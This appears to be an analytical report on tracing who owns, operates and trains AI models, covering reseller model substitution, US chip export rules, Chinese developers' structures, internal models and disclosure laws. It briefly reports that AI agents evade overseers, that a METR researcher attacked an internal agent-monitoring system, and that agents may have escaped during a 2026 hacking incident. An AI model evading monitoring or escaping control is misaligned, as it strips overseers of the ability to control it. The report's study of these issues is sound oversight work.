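A customer's invoice is a poor guide to who runs a model. When a business buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company sends the bill and keeps a fee. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless records the whole price as its own revenue, on the grounds that it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI disputes this accounting. Whichever treatment is right, the invoice does not show who owns the machine that produced the answer.

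Customers often cannot confirm which model they are using. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of AI models sold as online services, describes cases in which a reseller passes requests along and claims that the answers come from a particular company's model. Without some additional mechanism, the customer cannot check that claim, so a dishonest reseller could substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference.

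Zhou and colleagues call a service honest if, for every request, the probabilities of its possible answers are within a small distance, ε, of those of the model the customer contracted for, and if it charges exactly the published price for the amount of text processed. They find that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation. Researchers have also given the problem little attention. Only 13.3 percent of the studies concern honest service, availability and cost, and accountability combined, compared with 44.2 percent that concern whether models follow their rules.

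Statistical tests can sometimes work without that cooperation. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 online services that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared samples of each service's answers with answers they generated from Meta's published weights, and found differences for 11 services. A service may have compressed the model to save money or changed its settings, so a difference does not prove fraud.

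Comparing a provider's answers with those of a reference copy works well for Llama because anyone can download the model. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so a customer could compare a reseller's answers only with those from Anthropic's own service. A match would be good evidence that the reseller was supplying Claude, but it would not show whose machines Claude was running on.

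## Evidence from export controls and investigations: Chinese developers and offshore compute

US law requires cloud companies to find out whether a large customer belongs to a Chinese group, though it does not require them to identify most of their customers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which may have foreign subsidiaries, partners or suppliers that could buy or rent the chips for them. Sellers and data-centre operators therefore have to trace ownership. Investigations into suspected breaches also provide important evidence about who controls Chinese AI developers and where they train their models.

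### Where the parent has its headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore faces much the same licence requirement for these chips as its parent.

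The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. Its status became less clear in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a later and much broader set of chip rules. According to Quartz (2026), one question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end chips. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau (2026) issued guidance explaining that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied.

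The headquarters test does not count minority shareholders. If Overby Cloud were a Chinese company, its 15 percent stake in Tarn Holdings would not make Tarn Lab a Chinese buyer. The test also depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is registered, so it can cover the many Chinese technology groups whose parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. But a company can move its headquarters, as Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, did when it moved from China to Singapore in 2025. If a parent company's managers really work in Singapore, the test may no longer apply, even if the group has the same founders and investors.

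### The Entity List and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List is a US blacklist of companies and other bodies. Officials from several departments add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Suppliers need a licence to send a blacklisted company goods covered by US export law. For some companies, this requirement applies to ordinary items as well as chips.

Until September 2025, the Bureau treated each company in a group separately. Restrictions on a blacklisted company applied to its branches in the same country, which are legally part of it, but applied to a subsidiary only if the Bureau blacklisted that subsidiary too. A blacklisted company could therefore create a new subsidiary and buy through it until officials noticed.

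On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which blacklisted parties own a combined 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If one blacklisted company owns 35 percent of a business and another owns 15 percent, the rule applies, and the business faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions.

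The Bureau applies the ownership threshold to each link in a chain of companies and doesn't multiply the stakes together. Suppose a blacklisted company owns 60 percent of a Malaysian holding company, which in turn owns 60 percent of a data-centre company. The holding company is more than half owned by a blacklisted company, so the Bureau treats it as if it were blacklisted itself. Its 60 percent stake then brings the data-centre company under the rule, even though the first company's indirect interest is only 36 percent. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reproduces an official example in which the rule applies to two successive stakes of 50 percent, an indirect interest of only 25 percent.

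The same method can leave a larger interest outside the rule. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) describes an owner that holds 49 percent of one company, which owns 60 percent of a second, and holds the other 40 percent of the second company directly. The owner's total interest in the second company is about 69 percent. But the first company is just under the threshold, so its 60 percent stake doesn't count, and the direct 40 percent stake is too small on its own. The US Treasury, whose sanctions rule the Bureau copied, does not treat the second company as blocked, and Davis Polk expects the Bureau to do the same.

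The table compares the Affiliates Rule with the half-of-the-votes test that the FTC uses in merger cases. Votes are proportional to shares except in the last row, which uses the figures for Ida Lind's holding in Tarn Holdings.

| What a blacklisted party holds | Interest if multiplied | Does the Affiliates Rule apply? | Control under the half-of-the-votes test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of the target | 36 percent | Yes | Yes |
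| 50 percent of a company that owns 50 percent of the target | 25 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 49 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of the target, plus 40 percent directly | About 69 percent | Probably not | No |
| 20 percent of the target's shares, with 60 percent of its votes | 20 percent | No | Yes |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership, not control. If Ida Lind were on the Entity List and Tarn were a foreign group, the rule would not apply to Tarn Holdings, although she can outvote all its other shareholders. The Bureau could still blacklist the company by name. It also expects sellers to make further checks when a blacklisted party has a significant minority stake in the buyer, shares directors with it or shows other signs of control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* says that selling to a front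 or shell company acting for a blacklisted company is illegal, whoever owns the front or shell company.

The Affiliates Rule extends a blacklisting only to companies that the blacklisted company owns. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, points out that the rule does not apply to the parent of a blacklisted company. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to a sister company. If the Bureau blacklisted only Tarn Lab, Tarn Data Centres could keep buying chips, as long as they were not for the lab. The rule also exempts companies in the United States, even if a blacklisted company owns them outright.

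An exporter who knows that a buyer has a blacklisted shareholder, but cannot find out how much that shareholder owns, must resolve the uncertainty, apply for a licence or use one of the few exceptions. Liability is strict, so ignorance is no defence. Secrecy about ownership therefore works against the buyer, whereas under most disclosure laws missing ownership information is mainly a problem for the investigator.

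The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. The Bureau suspended it on 10 November 2025, after six weeks, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on its rare earth exports. The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, the older company-by-company approach applies again.

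Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the rule is suspended, not repealed, and that the Bureau could bring it back without further notice. It also advises that the duty to establish a buyer's ownership percentage still applies. That is doubtful, because the Bureau suspended its amendments to the part of the regulations that contains this duty. Careful exporters still have good reason to collect the information, since the rule could return in January.

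### Renting chips in a foreign data centre

Chinese companies could also rent time on someone else's chips instead of buying their own. The 2023 rules covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but did not specify whether that included chips in a foreign company's data centre that a Chinese customer used over the internet. Earlier official advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that supplying computing capacity fell outside export law because the supplier ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

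On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it will supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers companies that get access through an intermediary. If a data centre already has the chips when it begins to supply such a customer, its owner or operator needs the licence.

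"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations on that many chips would take more than ten years. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer uses, and a large customer is unlikely to fall below it by accident.

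A customer could still try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several operators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together only if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads over a network. A customer could easily split the work of answering users' questions between unconnected sites, but splitting a large training run would be very difficult because chips that are training one model have to exchange data constantly.

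It is less clear how to count several small Chinese customers at one site. Law firms' summaries sometimes refer to "a company" and sometimes to "companies", so an operator renting 300 chips to each of three such customers can't safely assume it is under the threshold.

### What an operator has to find out

The rule requires far more knowledge of a customer's group than a billing department normally has. An operator outside the United States would need to establish:

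- the customer's legal name, its headquarters and the headquarters of its ultimate parent
- who owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly
- whether the customer passes the computing power on to anyone else, and the same details for them
- how much computing power these customers receive across linked sites
- whether the customer uses it only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop, because the rule exempts these if the parties file a notice

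Suppose Overby Cloud has a data centre in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller's only customer is another Singapore company, whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The capacity is 16 million units, which is over the threshold. Overby's invoices show only a Singapore company paying for computing in Malaysia, so Overby has to ask the reseller who its customer is and then trace that customer's parent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

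If the reseller refuses to answer, Overby will have trouble buying more chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects chip suppliers to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. This gives the supplier a reason to press Overby for the information, and Overby a reason to press the reseller.

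Whether a licence is required depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the operator must also check for and record any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the embargoed countries. A Chinese investor with 69 percent of a customer, arranged as in Davis Polk's example, might not count as its ultimate parent. The operator's file should still show the stake, so the Bureau could find it and question the arrangement.

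The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to the Bureau monthly, including the parties and their ultimate parents. Officials will therefore receive a regular list, unavailable to outsiders, of which American groups are putting chips in those countries and in what quantities.

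Operators that were already supplying Chinese groups above the threshold have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau maintains that unlicensed supply has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls this position significant but contestable, and WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had pressed Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. A court might therefore find that the Bureau has no power over the service of renting out chips, which would weaken the legal basis for much of the customer checking. Operators have to comply in the meantime. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but that doesn't delay the rule.

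### Control by contract

Chinese groups often contain a link that ownership tests cannot detect. China restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including many internet services, so a company that raises money from foreign investors may not be able to own the Chinese business that holds the necessary licences. Lawyers instead link the two companies through a set of contracts.

In the usual arrangement, foreign investors buy shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns an ordinary subsidiary in China. The licensed business is a separate Chinese company, and its registered shareholders are typically the founders, who are Chinese citizens. These shareholders sign agreements that give the subsidiary the right to vote their shares, pledge the shares to it as security and grant it an option to buy them if the law ever allows. The licensed business also agrees to pay the subsidiary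 service fees that absorb most of its profit. Accountants then treat the licensed business as part of the Cayman group and call it a variable interest entity.

A Chinese company register would name the founders as the owners, and the Cayman company would not appear. Under US securities law, the Cayman company controls the licensed business, because the law's definition of control includes power "by contract". Under the Affiliates Rule, however, blacklisting the Cayman company would not extend to the licensed business, because the Cayman company owns none of it. The headquarters test avoids this problem inside China, where both companies are usually run from the same offices.

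Contractual control is also weaker than ownership. The holding company can't simply replace the licensed business's directors if the founders refuse to honour the agreements, and it may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce them. In 2011 Alibaba's foreign shareholders Yahoo and SoftBank had to negotiate for compensation after Jack Ma moved the payment service Alipay into a Chinese company he controlled and ended the contracts tying it to the group. So reading the contracts may not be enough to tell who would win a dispute over a model.

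### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, makes the V3 and R1 models. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Chinese company records show Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, as DeepSeek's controlling shareholder. Press accounts often describe DeepSeek instead as a subsidiary of High-Flyer. If Liang also controls High-Flyer, the two are sister companies under common control, like Tarn Lab and Tarn Data Centres.

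The resemblance extends to computing hardware. High-Flyer's AI unit announced in 2022 that it owned and ran a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and Reuters found patents for such clusters in its name. DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time. The paper does not state which company owned the chips. These facts are reasonably well documented, although they come from the companies themselves or from registers based on company filings.

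Claims that DeepSeek used illegally obtained chips rest on weaker public evidence. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in a report that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of US-restricted chips. The committee could demand answers from Nvidia but could not in practice inspect DeepSeek's computers, and it drew partly on outside analysts' estimates. Two months later, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to data centres there. The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded.

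In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series, which intermediaries had installed in foreign data centres and then dismantled. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers". Nvidia had earlier said that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s.

The allegations could all be true, since officials may have intelligence they can't publish. But nobody has publicly established how many restricted chips DeepSeek has, when it got them or which company owns them. The dates matter because any chip that High-Flyer bought before the relevant control took effect was legal, but would look the same in a server count as a smuggled one.

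### Zhipu and MiniMax

The evidence on ownership is much better for two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, because both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, is registered in China and sold its own shares directly, so investors do not depend on a Cayman parent. Its founders and their associates are the largest shareholder group but have well under half of the votes. Other investors include Alibaba, Tencent and local government funds. The United States blacklisted Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries by name in January 2025, alleging that its research helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

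While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a new Singapore subsidiary of Zhipu would not automatically be on the Entity List. It would still need a licence to buy advanced chips because its ultimate parent is in Beijing, so the suspension matters mainly for other goods.

MiniMax's parent is a Cayman Islands company whose founder has shares with extra votes, so a list of economic stakes understates his power. Alibaba is a large outside shareholder. The Hong Kong exchange requires companies with this sort of structure to describe in the prospectus any contracts through which the parent controls a Chinese business, so the prospectus is a better source than the Chinese register.

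Neither developer's prospectus establishes where the company trains its models. Zhipu's accounts show that most of its research spending in the first half of 2025 went on computing services, so it was evidently renting a lot of computing power. Hong Kong prospectuses commonly identify large suppliers only by a letter, and they don't have to give the address of a rented data centre.

### ByteDance and the foreign data centres

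ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, is privately held and publishes much less. It says global investors own about 60 percent of its Cayman parent, and its founder and its employees own about 20 percent each. A state-linked company owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese business and has the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance says this stake has no bearing on its operations outside China. A 1 percent holding would fall below every percentage threshold, even though a board seat may give its holder real influence.

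In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from foreign operators. The reported leases were not necessarily illegal, since renting was widely thought to be allowed at the time. ByteDance has disputed press figures about its chip spending.

The Wall Street Journal traced a smaller deal of this kind in more detail the same month. Aivres, an American server company, sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had arranged for a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech to use them. Inspur, a Chinese group on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres. The Affiliates Rule would not have applied to Aivres, because Inspur's stake was below half and Aivres is an American company. The November 2026 rule is based on the user's headquarters, which are in China, and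 2,300 chips more powerful than the H100 are far above its threshold. INF Tech told the newspaper that it complied with US export controls.

Investigators have not established which ByteDance company signs the leases, which models it trained at which sites, or whether copies of the weights remain there. Operators that want to keep supplying the group will have to apply to the Bureau for licences and disclose some of this information, including the customer and the location of the chips. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders may learn about these data centres only if someone leaks the details or the government brings a case.

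## Evidence from developers' own safety disclosures: where the strongest models sit

An investigator who has traced a developer's owners, landlords and chips still needs to know which models to ask about. The strongest model in a group is often available only to its own staff, so the developer's product list is a poor starting point. Outsiders learn about such models mostly from the developers themselves, or from evaluators the developers have given access.

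### Models that only staff can use

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had produced a result about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that the zeros of a certain function, which determine the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and the model raised that figure to 67.2 percent. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member who is not a mathematician ran the model in two sessions. He mostly sent it encouragement while it coordinated about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that each did part of the work.

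In September, Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using what it called a "general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". An internal model is therefore not always stronger than one with a product name.

On 2 December, Anthropic credited another internal Claude model with settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and that three independent checkers accepted it. But nothing in the proof identifies the model that found it, so Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that it was an internal one.

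Other groups have internal models too. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR work with the strongest models they had in-house.

Some of these models may never go on sale. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

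Announcements like these are good evidence that a model exists and roughly what it can do on a given date. They are a biased sample, since companies tend to announce successes. They also don't usually identify which company in the group trained the model or which companies hold copies.

### What the published documents cover

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models made available to third parties, so Anthropic won't have to publish one for Model 2 as long as it keeps the model in-house.

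Developers usually publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. System cards and similar announcements sometimes mention earlier internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, after 24 hours of testing for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training. But a system card appears only at release, which may be months after staff began using the model.

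The most relevant documents are confidential summaries in which large frontier developers assess the risks of using their own models internally. Developers must send these to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and New York will also require them from January 2027. Neither law specifies what a summary must contain, so a developer could probably describe all its internal models together without naming any of them or the companies whose staff use them.

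The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is a little more specific. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must describe to the EU's AI Office how it has used a model, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. These descriptions aren't public either. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

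### Who issues the safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so it matters which company made the promises.

The table shows frameworks that seven groups published in 2025, the year before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so an investigator should look for later versions.

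| Name on the framework | Document and date | Companies the name could mean | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Google LLC, its British research subsidiary, or the parent, Alphabet | Includes large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Meta Platforms, Inc. or a subsidiary | Limits access to a high-risk model to a small research team |
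| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Microsoft Corporation or a subsidiary | Promises to pause development, as well as release, if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Amazon.com, Inc., its cloud company or another subsidiary | Main promise concerns deployment; unclear whether that includes internal use |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The non-profit or a commercial company below it | Includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use |
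| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Anthropic, PBC or a subsidiary | Applies security rules to a powerful model's weights whether or not the model is on sale |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | X.AI Holdings Corp., X.AI Corp. or X.AI LLC | Main limits concern deployed systems; unclear whether they include internal use |

The name on a framework is usually a brand, so it is weak evidence of which legal entity is responsible. xAI stopped using its name less than a year after publishing its framework. These frameworks mostly refer to the developer as "we" without specifying whether that includes affiliates or companies the group buys later.

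SB 53 doesn't fill this gap, because a developer's framework has to cover only that developer's own frontier models. For example, SpaceX bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in August 2026. If Anysphere now trained a frontier model by itself, SpaceX's revenue would make Anysphere a large frontier developer, and it would need its own framework. The law doesn't specify whether Anysphere could adopt a sister company's framework.

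Companies made similar promises before any law required them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made since 2023, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public documentation, so a company could have protected its weights well without disclosing how.

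One of the zeros went to Inflection, which signed the commitments in July 2023, eight months before Microsoft hired most of its staff. The hiring did not transfer Inflection's commitments to Microsoft. Microsoft had also signed them, but a company that had not would have gained the team without the commitments.

Even a framework that clearly binds one company may not show who at that company can stop a model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best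 of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and the study graded written commitments, not what companies do. Its governance findings are the most useful for identifying who is in charge. The frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision to pause development, or who can veto it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the role of internal auditors. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California are better evidence of who is in charge than most safety frameworks, because they name a committee with the power to halt a release.

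### What developers could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard list of disclosures, made up of fifteen questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They developed the questions by reviewing research on internal deployment and on automating AI research and comparing it with what system cards already contain. They did not test the questions with developers, so the effort needed to answer them is uncertain, though they expect it to fall once a company has made an inventory of its internal models.

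Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if a lab uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems on which the lab trains them. Earlier researchers counted only models that the developer keeps entirely to itself. Under the newer definition, a model used for these tasks counts even if the public can also buy it, so a dangerous internal use doesn't drop out of the reports when the model goes on sale.

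For developers that can't answer everything, they recommend starting with four questions:

- Which worrying model behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

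A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. It would publish a summary and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because internal research often isn't tied to any release.

None of the fifteen questions covers which company trained the model or which companies hold its weights. The nearest one is about roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. If Tarn Lab answered that 400 employees can use its internal model, a regulator would also want to know that 150 of them work for Tarn Studio, since that affects whether the use is internal. The question could easily include which company employs them.

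Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. A developer could understate what its internal models can do, and nobody outside could test them. They propose giving outside evaluators closer access, and mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found new weaknesses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

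METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the most extensive access so far. Over about eleven weeks from mid-August, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of its access, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

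METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

The models behind this result were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These are informal estimates from interviews and internal messaging polls, so the exact numbers mean little,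 but they suggest that the internal model was noticeably better than Mythos 5.

As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear when the internal models are included.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly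 Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added in the private version that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish its main conclusions freely, including ones that were awkward for Anthropic two weeks before its stock market listing, which counts against the idea that Anthropic used its redaction rights to hide bad news.

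Earlier reviews involved less redaction. METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had no specific redactions to comment on, although the risk report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. The companies in the early 2026 pilot made few redactions that affected METR's conclusions. The November assessment was the first of these reviews to focus on how fast the company's research was moving and why, the subject that would most interest a competitor.

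METR's independence from AI developers is good but incomplete. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, but it relies on them for access and free computing, and any of them could decline the next assessment.

An investigator looking for the strongest models can learn from the assessment that at least three recent ones existed and when Anthropic finished training them, but not which products they correspond to. METR understood that even the codenames it received differed from Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published, and Model 3 or Model 4 might be an earlier stage of it, but outsiders can't tell. The dates also don't rule out Colossus as a training site, since Anthropic began using it in May.

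### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them for refusing, which gives it more power than METR. An exemption for research may prevent it from using that power to ask about unreleased models.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. It also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A developer could argue that an unreleased model falls under the first exclusion by definition, and that a model used only by its own researchers also falls under the second. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble supports the developer, suggesting that a model doesn't count as being on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not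 essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The opposing argument is based on how staff use the model. If the model writes much of the code for the next commercial release, it is arguably essential to a product. The Act also defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use, so a system that staff rely on every day may no longer be in development. The weakness of that argument is that the definition covers AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, while the duties at issue apply to models.

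Regulators can also draw on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. Suppose Tarn Lab sells one version of a model in Europe and keeps a stronger version, built from the same pre-training run, for its staff. On this reading, the internal version is part of a model already on the market, so the exemption no longer covers it. If Tarn Lab started again with a new pre-training run, the exemption might still apply. If Tarn Studio built the stronger version for its own purposes, the Commission would have to show that it was working on Tarn Lab's behalf.

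The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether this includes tests that go wrong. METR has investigated the behaviour of AI agents in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. A regulator could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once it affects another company's systems. The developer could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets up deliberately, which excludes an accidental escape. The wording favours the developer, but the result would be strange, because a carefully planned trial would fall under the Act while an uncontrolled one would not.

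The exemption may matter less than it seems for a developer that already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. That developer has to assess and reduce those risks and secure the model and the equipment it runs on, so the Commission can ask about its containment and testing practices, even if it can't ask about a particular unreleased model. A company that sells nothing in Europe would probably not have to answer.

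### Secrecy and the name of the company

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The second reason is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy because it would hold even if Anthropic didn't care about its profits. But outsiders who can't see the evidence can't judge how useful it would be to a competitor.

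Charnock and colleagues give other reasons for withholding information. Describing a safeguard in detail can help someone evade it. Revealing that a company has shifted computing power towards internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Companies may also avoid examining themselves closely if they have to publish whatever they find.

These reasons apply very unevenly to the facts that a regulator needs in order to address the right company:

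| Fact about an internal model | What a competitor or thief would learn | Who could safely receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name of the company that trained it | Almost nothing | The public |
| Companies whose staff use it | Little | The public |
| Whether training passed 10^26 operations | That a large new model exists | The regulator at once, the public after a delay |
| Companies that hold the weights, and where | Where to attempt a theft | The regulator only |
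| What made the training faster | How to copy it | An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement |

Anthropic's redactions are mainly in the last row, where the case for secrecy is strongest. That case doesn't apply to the first two rows, and few developers would lose anything by publishing the facts in them.

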